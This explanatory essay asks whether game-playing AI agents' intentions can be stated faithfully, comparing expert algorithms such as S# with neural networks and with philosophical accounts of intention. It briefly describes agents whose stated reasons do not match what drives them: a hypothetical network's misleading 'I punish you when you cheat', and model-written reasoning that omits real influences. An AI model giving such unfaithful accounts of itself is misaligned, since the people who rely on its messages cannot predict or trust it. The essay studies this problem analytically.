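# Can a machine's intentions be put into human terms? Expert algorithms and neural networks compared

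## Repeated games, agents and what counts as an intention

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Agents trade shares, drive cars and negotiate prices, often with people whose interests only partly match their own. Those people do better if they know what the agent is going to do. A program can easily print "I will cooperate if you do", but it is hard to make that sentence true of the process that chooses its actions. How hard seems to depend on the kind of process. The difference is clearest in a small game, where everyone knows what each player stands to win and can check afterwards what each player did.

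### Two agents in one game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, use a version with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The agent's points come first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

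In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting: 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two self-interested players therefore get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round and can react to what happened before, so a player who defects in one round may lose points in later ones. Each player now needs a strategy, a rule for the whole series of rounds. The exact technical term is policy, the full rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation.

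The first of two agents that both play this game well follows a strategy that fits in one sentence: "I cooperate while you do, and if you cheat I punish you until you have gained nothing." If the partner cheats once, it collects 5 points where honest play would have brought 3. The agent then defects, and the partner's best reply is to defect as well, for 1 point. After one round of punishment the partner has 6 points, the same as an honest player would have. Under the exact rule that Crandall and colleagues give, the punishment continues until the partner has fewer points than honest play would have brought, which takes a second round (7 points against 9). The agent then goes back to cooperating. This strategy has a name, people can identify it from a short everyday description, and anyone who understands the sentence can work out the agent's next move by hand.

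The second agent is a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. The program turns the recent history of play into a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them through several layers, and ends with one number for each possible action. Over many games, training has shifted the adjustable numbers towards whatever earned more points. This round the network outputs 0.83 for "cooperate", and the program cooperates with that probability. The output doesn't show whether the other 0.17 is caution, a test of the partner's patience, or noise left over from training. It also doesn't show what happens if the partner cheats next. Anyone can find that out by running the network on a history that includes a cheat, but the result will again be a number.

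Suppose the players can now exchange messages before each round. Game theorists call these messages cheap talk because sending them has no direct effect on payoffs and does not bind the sender. The first agent has an obvious message to send, but the second has only the number 0.83.

Crandall and colleagues claimed in 2018 that this contrast is general. They use "expert" to mean a complete strategy that an algorithm can follow, not a human specialist. An expert algorithm has a finite set of experts and learns which one to follow. They argue that most machine-learning algorithms use low-level internal representations that are hard for people to understand or put into words, especially in a way that carries over from one game to the next. An expert algorithm avoids this problem because each of its experts embodies an idea people already have, such as a fair split or punishment followed by forgiveness.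 People can therefore learn what the algorithm is doing from a report of which expert it is following and what stage that expert has reached. Their expert algorithm, S#, generates its messages this way. In their final study, people and S# reached mutual cooperation twice as often when the players could talk as when they could not.

Much of the second half of the claim depends on the word "easily". Crandall and colleagues also write that the messages describe the algorithm's "intentionality". They use the word in its everyday sense, which is too loose to settle whether the second agent has intentions it cannot express or has none.

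### Plans that settle something

An intention can be defined as a plan that an agent has settled on and that governs its later actions until the agent completes or drops it. A stated intention is a message in which an agent says what it plans to do, and sometimes why.

Having a goal is not enough for having an intention. Both agents aim for points, but that does not determine what either intends to do in round 13. A prediction is not an intention either, since a spectator who has watched two hundred rounds may forecast the next move very well without intending anything. Agents also cause many things they do not intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes someone hired to pump water into a house who keeps pumping after learning that the water is poisoned. The pumper causes and foresees the poisoning, and on that account even does it intentionally, but intends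 only to pump the water.

Philosophers dispute some of these distinctions. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, hold that intending to do something is just believing that one will do it, provided the belief rests on practical reasoning. On this view, the spectator and the player may believe exactly the same thing about the next move and differ only in that the spectator's belief is based on the record, while the player's is based on reasons for making the move. Engineers could likewise give a network an extra output that forecasts its own next move very accurately, but on this view it would be only a forecast unless it came from the same reasoning that picks the move.

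The encyclopedia also distinguishes intention for the future (I intend to finish by Friday) from the intention with which someone acts (I am typing in order to finish). Much of the disagreement between theories of machine intention arises because some start from the first kind and others from the second.

Bratman (1987) begins with intentions about the future, which he treats as parts of plans. These plans are partial, settling some things and leaving the rest open. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives the example of his own flight home to San Francisco on Sunday. Because he intends to take it, he has to work out how to get to the airport. His plan to see an old friend that afternoon rules out the afternoon limousine. He sticks to his plans by default, because deliberation takes time and other people have arranged their day around his. This holds even in some cases where reconsidering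 would have changed his mind, if reconsidering would have done more harm than good. Bratman contrasts this view with a remark by Donald Davidson, who compared a present intention to an interim report, good only for as long as the beliefs behind it hold.

The comparison fits the two agents rather well. After S# picks an expert, it follows that expert for a fixed number of rounds before choosing again, so the program contains something that settles what to do and stays settled for a while. The network recalculates its 0.83 each round. This seems to be an interim report at most, unless the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) carry a plan from one step to the next, as researchers have found in some networks.

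How firmly must an agent stick to a plan before the plan counts as an intention? Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, answer with logic: they define commitment by the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. A 1994 survey of agent theories sets out the core of their definition in its entry *Cohen and Levesque*. An agent has a persistent goal that p if

- it wants p to become true at some point and believes that p is not true now, and
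- it does not give p up until it believes either that p has come true or that p never will.

Intending an action then means having the persistent goal of having done it after believing that one was about to do it. The belief requirement excludes lucky accidents.

While punishing a cheat, the first agent fits this definition well. Its p is "the cheat has lost the gain", and it defects until p holds. The same strategy fits less well inside an expert algorithm. After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm may drop the strategy because it has earned too little, even though the cheat still has the gain and the agent could still take it away. Cohen and Levesque allow for this, since they let an agent hold an intention relative to background beliefs and other goals. The full statement would then be "I will punish you until you have gained nothing, as long as I think this strategy earns enough."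 A partner who hears only the first half will think the commitment is firmer than it is.

Engineers have built software on this family of ideas. A belief-desire-intention agent keeps one record of what it takes to be true, another of what it is trying to achieve, and a third of the plans it has adopted. In each cycle it updates the first record, checks whether any adopted plan is finished or hopeless, and takes the next step of a plan that is neither. It can state its intentions by printing the third record. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, recommend joining such records to language models. The models could propose the contents, which engineers used to write by hand at great expense. The records would make contradictions visible. The design is less useful for an agent that is entirely a neural network, because nothing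 in a trained network is labelled as the place where its intentions are recorded.

### The outcome the agent was after

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, also object that belief-desire-intention frameworks take intention as a given and combine poorly with statistical learning. They want a definition that works on trained systems, and they start with the other kind of intention, the intention with which an agent acts. Their definition supposes that the agent had acted differently but the outcome had come about anyway. If the agent would then have been no worse off, it intended that outcome. Alice, for instance, gives her plants water so that they grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were bound to grow without it.

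The definition separates aims from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Let the insurance be worth 10 to him and the trouble and risk cost him 2, so that burning is worth 8 and doing nothing is worth 0. Guarantee him the insurance money and doing nothing is worth 10, which beats 8, so he intended to collect. Guarantee instead that the car is a wreck whatever he does, and doing nothing is still worth 0. He did not intend the car. In symbols, with π for the policy the agent follows, π̂ for one it could have followed instead, U for its utility and Y for the set of outcomes in question, the condition is

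E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it].

Y has to be a set because people often act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. It also has to be the smallest sufficient set, or it could include any side effect. The expectations are based on the agent's own beliefs about the world. For example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who happens to be the uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

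Researchers usually can't inspect that picture in a trained system, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which they fix the outcome and check whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent would act optimally under every such change and changes its policy only to gain utility.

If a referee takes 3 points from anyone who cheats, a partner who cheats the punishing agent ends up with 2 points instead of the 3 that honest play would have brought. The agent then counts no gain to remove and keeps cooperating. Its behaviour changes when the gain is removed for it, so it intended to remove the gain. (Strictly, the definition compares whole policies, and a fixed program has only one, but Ward and colleagues count a change in behaviour when they test real systems, and the same reading is used here.) The partner's annoyance is a side effect,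 because the agent would punish in the same way if the annoyance were guaranteed. The agent would also still punish if the partner's return to cooperation were guaranteed, because its rule depends on points and not on what the partner will do next. So the strategy does not intend to bring the partner back, although that is the obvious reason for giving it to an agent. "I am punishing you so that we can cooperate again" would describe the designers' purpose better than the program's.

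Ward and colleagues apply the same test to neural networks, including agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right end of the level. One network kept running to the end even when the coin was placed right in front of it, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. Another network, trained with coins in many places, changed course, so it had intended to get the coin. They also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Told to make the user say "banana", it stopped trying once the user said the word but continued when the user said "apple". In a more problematic case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make a bomb. More likely, the added sentence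 revealed what the text was about or made GPT-4 favor caution over helpfulness. Ward and colleagues concede that the test alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A partner in a game faces a further limit, because the test can only check an intention that somebody has already guessed. Somebody has to think of the coin as a possible goal before the test can confirm or refute "it wants the coin".

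### Reading intentions off behaviour

All of these accounts assume that the agent has an intention, or a preference behind it, for an observer to find. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, assumes less. People can predict a system from its physics, or from its design, as they do with an alarm clock whose works they have never seen. They can also take what he calls the intentional stance, which means treating the system as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett counts any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively as a believer in the fullest sense, and requires no further fact about it. He excludes a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it wished to stay where it is, because assuming that wish gives people no prediction they could not make without it.

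On this view, if "it cooperates while you do and punishes cheating" predicts the network's moves as well as it predicts the rule-follower's, both have that intention, regardless of their architecture. This is a serious challenge to the 2018 claim because it places the whole difficulty with the observer, who only has to find the sentence that predicts best, rather than with the machine.

However, Dennett distinguishes two empirical claims, which limits the challenge. The first, which he thinks is beyond doubt, is that people's behaviour fits a pattern of beliefs and desires. The second, which he considers plausible but unproven, is that a matching pattern exists inside the head, with a separate working part for each belief. A sentence about a network can be true of its behaviour but false of its internal structure. Much of the difference between a network and the expert algorithm is that the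 algorithm's two patterns match by design, because the sentence describes the same piece of program that produces the punishing.

Dennett also remarks that language forces people to be more definite than they are. A customer who orders baked beans has no particular number in mind. If a waiter asked how many, the customer would have to make up a number, and would then have an interest in getting exactly that many. An agent that must choose one sentence from a menu is in the same position. Its 0.83 may not match any sentence on the menu, and picking one can either report a plan the agent already had or create a new one.

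Inferring intentions from behaviour also works best when the goals are already known, a point that *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes about language models. An observer can safely guess that a dog wants to eat or to flee, and can then infer what it believes from how it acts. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and in plain conversation its actions are hard to separate from its statements. A repeated game removes much of both problems, because the payoff table defines what can be won and the moves are separate from the messages.

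In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes looking inside AI systems and interpreting them by their attitudes to propositions, such as what they believe, what they want and how probable they take things to be. He lists intention among these attitudes. He argues that finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a network is not enough, because the network might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and might hold either as a goal or as a mere supposition. His long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. His sample log, for a chess program, lists the goal of winning the game, the judgement (at a probability of 0.8) that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

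A programmer could write such a log for the punishing agent in an afternoon. It would list the goal (the cheat ends up behind), the judgement (the cheat is still 2 points ahead) and the action (defect), each of which is a variable in the program. For the network, researchers have to work out the entries from weights and activations, and Chalmers expects the general project to take decades. He adds that the usual methods for reading networks find states that resemble beliefs, and that it is not obvious how to extend them to goals. If he is right, this supports Crandall and colleagues, because stating an intention depends above all on knowing the goals.

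### A thermostat and an unused threat

A thermostat shows how permissive each account of intention is. A thermostat set to 70 degrees in a room at 60 intends nothing by Bratman's standard, because it has no half-finished plan to fill in and no rival option to rule out. Cohen and Levesque's conditions are easier to meet. If the thermostat is granted something like beliefs, it meets them, because it has a target, detects that the room is below it, and keeps the boiler on until the room is warm. It also passes the behavioural test of Ward and colleagues. If sunshine had warmed the room to 70 degrees, the boiler would have stayed off, so the test counts the thermostat as intending the warmth. Ward and colleagues admit that the test may ascribe intent to any system that adapts. Chalmers is content to say that a thermostat has goals, in a generalised sense that requires no mind.

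Dennett accepts the thermostat too, as the lowest case on a scale with no single point at which real belief begins. But he notes that little about its states ties them to heat, since the same mechanism would regulate water if it were connected to a water tank. "It wants the room warmer" is the right description because of what the mechanism is connected to. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes the stricter condition that talk of wants and beliefs is justified only when it unites many kinds of behaviour that no single mechanism unites, as it does for an animal's search for food. A single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so describing it in these terms adds nothing.

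By that measure, the punishing strategy ranks only a little higher than a thermostat, because it runs until a total crosses a threshold. An expert algorithm ranks higher because it has another layer that compares several such strategies, chooses one and keeps to it for a time. If anything in S# counts as an intention in Bratman's sense, it is this choice of expert.

A threat that works raises the opposite difficulty. An agent announces that it will punish cheating, its partner never cheats, and the two cooperate for a hundred rounds. The record is identical to that of an agent that would have tolerated any amount of cheating. Cohen and Levesque's basic definition has trouble here because punishing the partner is not one of the agent's goals. The test of Ward and colleagues identifies the partner's cooperation as the purpose of the threat, but it does not cover a punishment that never took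 place. Bratman's account handles this case better, since a plan can settle what to do in a situation that never arises. Dennett's can handle it too, provided that "behaviour" includes what the agent would have done. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationists in Dennett's tradition and their narrow dispositionalist rivals agree that what counts is how a system is disposed to act.

The threat also raises the question of why a rational agent would carry it out. Suppose the partner cheats and then offers a fresh start. Accepting would bring the agent 3 points a round, while two rounds of punishment against a partner who defects back would bring 1 each, so the agent loses 4 points by carrying out the threat. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes the philosopher David Gauthier's answer. It can be rational to commit oneself to an action one would rather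 not perform when the time comes, and then to perform it, so long as one expects to do better that way than by making no commitment. A program can have the commitment built in. An observer can read the punishing branch in the first agent's code even if it never runs, but has to stage the cheating to see how the network responds.

### Understood, faithful, kept

There is no agreed account of what an intention is, but a partner who receives a message does not need one. One can still ask whether people understand the stated intention, whether it is faithful to the process that produces the behaviour, and whether the agent keeps to it. A method that does well on one of these tests may fail another.

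People understand an agent's statement if they can say what the agent will do in the situations it covers. If the network agent published all its weights and, each round, all its activations, the statement would be completely faithful, because the agent cannot depart from the process that produces its actions. But its partner would learn nothing from it about what the agent will do.

A faithful statement reports what actually produces the behaviour, not just a plausible cause. Suppose a network sends the message "I punish you when you cheat", but it actually punishes whenever its own score drops to 0. In the payoff table above, the agent scores 0 only when it cooperates and the partner defects, so the message is clear and fits every move the agent makes. Then a referee fines the agent 3 points, for an unrelated reason, in a round where both players cooperated. The agent's score drops to 0,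 and it punishes a partner who did not cheat. This is a practical worry with language models. Mirsky and colleagues point out that the reasoning a model writes out can omit factors that influenced its answer.

An agent keeps a stated intention if its later actions match it. Cheap talk doesn't guarantee that they will, and a threat that nobody triggers is never tested. In the study by Crandall and colleagues, a sizable share of the human players broke some of their promises, while S# typically carried out the plans it proposed. An expert algorithm can still fail to carry out a plan without having lied. Suppose it announces "I cooperate while you do", and the expert in charge at that moment does exactly this. Some rounds later, the algorithm has earned less than it has come to expect, so it switches to an expert that tries to take 5 for itself. The partner, who is still cooperating, gets 0.

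## How an expert algorithm turns its strategy into speech

The value of an expert algorithm's announcement depends on where its plans come from, what makes it drop a plan, and which part of the program writes the messages. Crandall and colleagues built S# by extending an older expert algorithm, S++, to send messages and take account of its partner's. When the players cannot talk, S# and S++ are the same program.

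### Computing the experts

S++ computes its experts before the first round, from the description of the game alone. For every pair of moves, it combines the two players' payoffs into one score:

score = ω × agent's payoff + (1 − ω) × partner's payoff

The weight ω (omega) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the agent's own points count relative to its partner's. S++ then finds the pair of moves with the highest weighted score, as if a single planner controlled both players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, an ω of 0.5 gives mutual cooperation a score of 3, one-sided defection 2.5 and mutual defection 1. The best joint plan is mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3 points. An ω of 0.1 makes the partner's points count nine times as much as the agent's, so the best plan is for the agent to cooperate while the partner defects, which gives the agent 0 points and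 the partner 5. An ω of 0.9 gives the reverse. Mutual defection is never the best plan at any weight, because both players do better by cooperating.

In games with several moves per round, a move also has to get credit for what it leads to. S++ treats such a game as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence under uncertainty. The value of the joint action a in stage s of the round is

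Q(s, a) = score(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where P is the probability that the game moves on to stage s′, V(s′) is the value of the best joint action there, and the sum runs over all the possible next stages. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one stage, so the second term disappears.

S++ also considers alternating between two of these plans. Alternating between (5, 0) and (0, 5) gives each player an average of 2.5 points a round. Alternating between (3, 3) and (5, 0) gives (4, 1.5), and alternating between (3, 3) and (0, 5) gives (1.5, 4). The program considers no cycles longer than two rounds because a partner would find them hard to follow, so the need to be understood limits its strategies before it sends any messages.

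S++ keeps five compromises from this list. One is the most equal. Two others are the best for the agent and the best for the partner, provided the other player still gets at least its maximin value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 point by always defecting. The best compromise for the agent is therefore (4, 1.5) rather than (5, 0), because a partner who got 0 would do better by always defecting. S++ picks the remaining two so that the five are far apart.

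Each compromise yields two experts, one that punishes and one that doesn't. With three more, the version that played against people had 13:

| Experts | Number | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Expectant followers | 5 | Play the agent's part of one compromise, round after round |
| Trigger strategies | 5 | Do the same, but punish a partner who departs from the plan until the gain is gone |
| Preventative strategy | 1 | As the name suggests, tries to stop exploitation before it happens |
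| Maximin strategy | 1 | Secures the agent's guaranteed minimum |
| Model-based learner | 1 | Estimates how the partner behaves and works out the best reply |

Some well-known strategies appear in this set without anyone deliberately adding them. The follower that aims at (3, 3) always cooperates. One trigger strategy is a generous version of tit for tat, which answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection but sometimes forgives a defection. Another resembles a strategy named Bully, which insists on the larger share and punishes a partner who refuses. Unlike the others, the learner has no fixed offer. Against a partner who always cooperates, it soon learns always to defect.

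### Choosing an expert and giving it up

S++ chooses among the 13 with the help of one number, the aspiration level α (alpha), which is the average payoff per round that the algorithm currently takes to be achievable. For each expert it also computes a potential, ρ (rho), the highest payoff it could expect from following that expert. It then keeps only the experts that could meet the aspiration:

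E(t) = {experts j for which ρⱼ(t) ≥ α(t)}

The program picks one of these by satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues, in *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*, describe the effect in an earlier version: the algorithm goes on using an expert that earns more than the aspiration level, while an expert that earns less is liable to lose its place. S++ follows its choice for m rounds and then adjusts the aspiration level:

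α(t + m) = λᵐ α(t) + (1 − λᵐ) R

R is the average payoff over those m rounds. The learning rate λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1, and the aspiration moves more slowly the closer λ is to 1. The exponent m gives the same result as m small adjustments, one per round.

Suppose the aspiration level is 3, λ is 0.9, and the agent has just spent four rounds in mutual defection, earning 1 point in each. Since 0.9⁴ is about 0.656, the new aspiration level is 0.656 × 3 + 0.344 × 1, or about 2.31. An expert that offers to take turns at 5 and 0 averages 2.5 points a round, so it now meets the aspiration level, which it did not before. If the defection goes on for another 12 rounds, the aspiration level falls to about 1.37, and the lopsided plan that gives S++ 1.5 and its partner 4 also becomes eligible.

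A stubborn partner can therefore make S++ give in, and in some cases that is the right response. In simulations of Chicken, a game in which both players lose badly if neither gives way, S++ learned to accept the smaller share from Bully, which was the best it could do against that partner. Against a copy of itself, it first tried to bully and, when that failed, switched to fair and cooperative experts. Against one of the reinforcement learners, it held out for the larger share until the learner accepted the smaller one.

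The same mechanism makes S++ a steady partner once both players cooperate. If the aspiration level has settled at about 3, the current expert's payoffs match it, so little triggers a switch to another expert. Crandall and colleagues call this tendency loyalty, and it is one reason S# usually keeps a promise to cooperate. The promise still depends on the aspiration level, which the partner never sees.

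### How S++ did against 24 rivals

None of this would matter much if S++ played badly. Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms, S++ included, in 144 types of two-player game with two actions each, over 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. They ranked the algorithms on six measures:

- the average payoff against all partners
- the share of partners against which an algorithm earned more than any other did
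- the worst relative score
- how common an algorithm became over 10,000 generations of simulated evolution, in which successful algorithms spread
- the results of two kinds of elimination tournament, which count as two measures.

S++ ranked first or second on each of six measures at each of three game lengths, and no other algorithm stayed near the top throughout.

| Algorithm | Best rank | Mean rank | Worst rank |
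|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Manipulator | 2 | 3.7 | 8 |
| Bully | 1 | 4.8 | 20 |
| S++ with simpler experts | 2 | 6.1 | 10 |
| EEE | 2 | 9.1 | 14 |
| Generous tit for tat | 8 | 15.3 | 23 |
| Exp3 | 6 | 17.2 | 25 |
| Random play | 23 | 24.4 | 25 |

The table shows that both the selection rule and the set of experts matter to S++'s performance. EEE and Exp3 are also expert algorithms, but they choose among the experts in more conventional ways. EEE, for example, mostly follows whichever expert has earned the most so far and sometimes tries another at random. Both ranked far below S++, even with the same rich set of experts. With a simpler set, S++ fell from an average rank of 1.2 to 6.1. Generous tit for tat, a famous success in the Prisoner's Dilemma, ranked between 8th and 11th in the 100-round games and between 20th and 23rd in the longest ones, because it does not adapt to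 its partner.

Exp3 belongs to a family of algorithms that minimise regret, an approach central to the champion poker programs of the time. Regret measures how much more the agent would have earned with some other strategy against the moves its partner actually made. This can be badly misleading in a repeated game. If the partner cooperates only because the agent does, the agent will seem to have lost 2 points in every round by not defecting, even though the partner would have stopped cooperating at once if it had. Crandall therefore proposed a different measure, disappointment, in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*. Minimising disappointment, unlike minimising regret, is equivalent to maximising payoffs in a repeated game, though in general no algorithm can guarantee that it will eliminate disappointment.

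All the partners in the comparison were other algorithms, the games had one move per round, and none of the 25 algorithms was a deep neural network. The comparison shows that an algorithm with a small set of describable strategies can play very well, but leaves open whether a large network could play better. S++ succeeded with other algorithms, but without messages it did not reliably reach cooperation with human partners, so the group gave it a way to talk.

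### A proposal, a threat and a pardon

S# gives each expert a Mealy machine, a type of finite-state machine. It has a list of states and rules for how events move the program between them, and a change of state can also produce an output, here a message from a fixed list of 19. A trigger strategy already has to record whether it is making its offer or punishing, and whether the partner has yet to lose what it gained. The machine therefore needs little extra information to produce messages that report these changes as they happen.

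The table below follows a trigger strategy that offers mutual cooperation to a partner who cheats once. The wording comes from the earlier version by Oudah and colleagues, whose machine goes through much the same steps.

| What happens in the game | What the program registers | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| The expert takes over | The offer stands | "Let's cooperate with each other", and a threat to punish otherwise |
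| Both players cooperate | The payoff is satisfactory | "Excellent!" |
| The partner defects and gets 5 instead of 3 | The partner has profited by deviating | An insult, a complaint that names the expected move, and "You will pay for this!" |
| Both defect; the partner has 6 points, as honest play would have brought | The partner earned less in this round than by cooperating | "Take that!" |
| Both defect; the partner has 7 points instead of 9 | The punishment is complete | "I forgive you", and a reminder that cooperation pays both players more |

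The earlier machine also tracks how long things have gone well. It sends a word of praise after each of the first five satisfactory rounds and nothing after the sixth. After the seventh it sends "Sweet. We are getting rich", with a suggestion to continue. It then sends nothing more while the cooperation lasts.

Oudah and colleagues divide such messages into feedback, which comments on what has happened, and planning talk, which proposes something or announces what the agent will do. They expected that most learning algorithms could, with some care, produce feedback, since any of them can compare a payoff with the expected one. They thought planning talk would be much harder for most of them, but an expert algorithm can derive it directly from the current expert's offer and punishment.

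Their version also announces when one expert replaces another, with a phrase such as "I've changed my mind". It adds something like "I'll let you off this time" if the switch leaves a promised punishment unfinished. This partly solves the problem of dropped plans, since the partner learns that the old plan is over. But "I'll let you off" describes the switch as mercy, when the actual cause may be that the punishing expert was earning too little. The partner can understand the message, see the agent keep to it, and still be wrong about why the punishment stopped.

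### What the designers were aiming for

Crandall and colleagues designed the messages to work in any game, match the agent's actions, and make sense to people. They therefore tied the messages to five ideas that people already use with one another, each of which has a counterpart in the program. S++ assesses how well it is doing by comparing its payoffs with the aspiration level. The possible compromises differ in how fair they are. An offer specifies what each player should do next. Punishment and forgiveness correspond to entering and leaving the punishing phase of a trigger strategy.

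None of these ideas depends on a particular game. Crandall and colleagues describe a simulated electricity network in which two players with unequal payoffs have to share energy. The rules are nothing like those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but S++ finds a similar range of compromises, from those that favour one player to those that favour the other. A message about a fair deal, or about who gets more, can therefore refer to the same kind of thing in both games.

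Their second aim, which they call fidelity between signals and actions, comes closest to asking whether the agent keeps its word. The design also does well on faithfulness, since the same piece of program produces both the threat and the punishment. A real event lies behind these messages, but nothing in S# corresponds to anger when it sends "Curse you!", or to the pleasure it expresses while reducing its partner's payoff.

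Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018), in *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, separated the events that cause a message from the words used to express it. They listed events such as "the partner profited from its defection" or "the algorithm forgives its partner", then wrote several sets of phrases for the same events. One set follows the advice of Dale Carnegie, author of a classic guide to getting on with people, and avoids criticism. Another, named after the bully in *Back to the Future*, belittles the partner. A third, named after Spock from *Star Trek*, reports facts without emotions or opinions. They also attached the mechanism to EEE, which chooses its experts differently from S++. The speech therefore doesn't depend on the aspiration rule, though the program must have events such as punishing and forgiving to report.

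### When the plan is too long to say

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, S# can state a plan exactly, by naming the move that each player should make. In games with many moves per round this no longer works well. Crandall and colleagues use the Block Game, in which two players share nine blocks in three shapes and three colours. They take turns picking until each has three. A player scores the sum of the numbers on the blocks if all three have the same shape, all three have the same colour, or no two share either. Otherwise the player loses a quarter of that sum. The best-known ways to divide the blocks are these:

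| Division | Points per round | Average if the players take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Squares and triangles | 40 and 10 | 25 each |
| Red blocks and blue blocks | 23 and 17 | 20 each |
| All different for both players | 18 and 18 | 18 each |

Crandall (2015), in *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming*, showed how to find good experts for such a game by reducing its many stages to a handful of strategies, so the agent again only has to choose from a short list. But each strategy now covers a whole series of picks by both players, and people do not describe their plans pick by pick. S# instead sends phrases such as "Let's cooperate" or "I get the higher payoff" and relies on its partner to work out the details.

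The shorter message is easier to understand but less specific, since all three rows of the table could count as cooperating. A partner who takes "Let's cooperate" to mean 18 points each may feel cheated when the agent collects all the squares, even if the agent plans to let the partner have them in the next round. In the earlier version, Oudah and colleagues addressed this by having the program announce that the players would take turns and whose turn it was to get more.

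The same vagueness affects how S# interprets its partner's messages. If the partner proposes something "fair", S# treats this as a plan with payoffs close to the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over their maximin values. Either player can guarantee 18 points in the Block Game, so taking turns with the squares gives each a gain of 7 and a product of 49, while taking turns with the red blocks gives each a gain of 2 and a product of 4.

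### When S# listens and when it falls silent

A proposal from the partner can save S# a good deal of trial and error. S# first checks whether the proposed plan would be good enough for it. If so, it looks for the experts whose own offers match the proposal and applies the usual aspiration test to those alone:

E(t) = {experts j that match the proposal and for which ρⱼ(t) ≥ α(t)}

Suppose the partner proposes mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma while the aspiration level is 2.31. S# then considers only experts that aim at (3, 3), among them the follower that always cooperates and the trigger strategy that punishes cheating. If none of them is good enough to meet the aspiration level, S# ignores the proposal and chooses as S++ would. Neuroscience News quotes several messages from the experiments, including "I accept your last proposal". Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues also list two kinds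 of refusal among their events, one for proposals that seem unfair and one for partners the algorithm does not trust.

If S# always listened, a partner could propose cooperation in every round and then defect. S# would keep accepting and keep losing as long as its aspiration level was 3 or lower. So the more often a partner breaks its own proposals, the less often S# listens.

S# also stops speaking when its partner repeatedly ignores its proposals. Crandall and colleagues give as reasons that a hostile partner can exploit an agent that honestly reveals its internal state, and that people themselves use the silent treatment to punish and to show displeasure. Both reasons are sensible, but they mean that S# explains itself least when the relationship is going badly, which is when its partner may most need to know what will happen next. S# still has a plan while it is silent, because the expert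 in charge keeps playing exactly as before.

### Giving a reason to expect success

S# can announce that it will punish cheating, but it can explain little about why it expects punishment to work, because it represents the potential of a trigger strategy as just a number. If the strategy fails, S# lowers its aspiration level without recording the cause. *AlegAATr the Bandit*, by Pedersen and Crandall, describes a later algorithm, AlegAATr, that keeps track of causes.

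AlegAATr also chooses from a small set of complete strategies, which Pedersen and Crandall call generators. The designers write down what has to be true for each one to work. In repeated games, the generator Coop-Punish plays the agent's part of the Nash bargaining solution and punishes a partner who gains by deviating. It assumes that the partner is willing to cooperate and that punishment will bring a partner who defects back to cooperation. Bully-Punish demands the larger share and assumes that the partner is willing to accept this. Small programs called checkers monitor the game and give each assumption a score between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The first version used 19 checkers for six generators.

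The scores at time t form a list, x. AlegAATr uses it to correct the payoff that each generator promises on paper:

predicted payoff = η(x, s) × promised payoff

The correction η (eta) depends on the scores and on the state of the game, s. AlegAATr learns it from practice games, including games in which the assumptions fail. For instance, if Coop-Punish's estimated payoff is 60 points a round but it has earned only half its estimate in similar situations, the predicted payoff is 30 (the one-half is an invented figure). In the simplest version, AlegAATr then follows the generator with the highest predicted payoff.

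In a simulated Prisoner's Dilemma that paid 60 points each for mutual cooperation, two copies of AlegAATr began with Coop-Punish. By about the sixth round, the other's steady cooperation led each copy to predict that Bully-Punish would earn more, and both switched to it. When each then encountered defection, its predictions changed again, and both returned to Coop-Punish for the rest of the game. In another simulation, AlegAATr's partner always defected until round 11, then switched to Coop-Punish. AlegAATr immediately raised its predictions for the cooperative generators and soon cooperated most of the time. Across three games of 20 rounds each, it earned more than S++, although a small study with human partners found no clear difference between the two.

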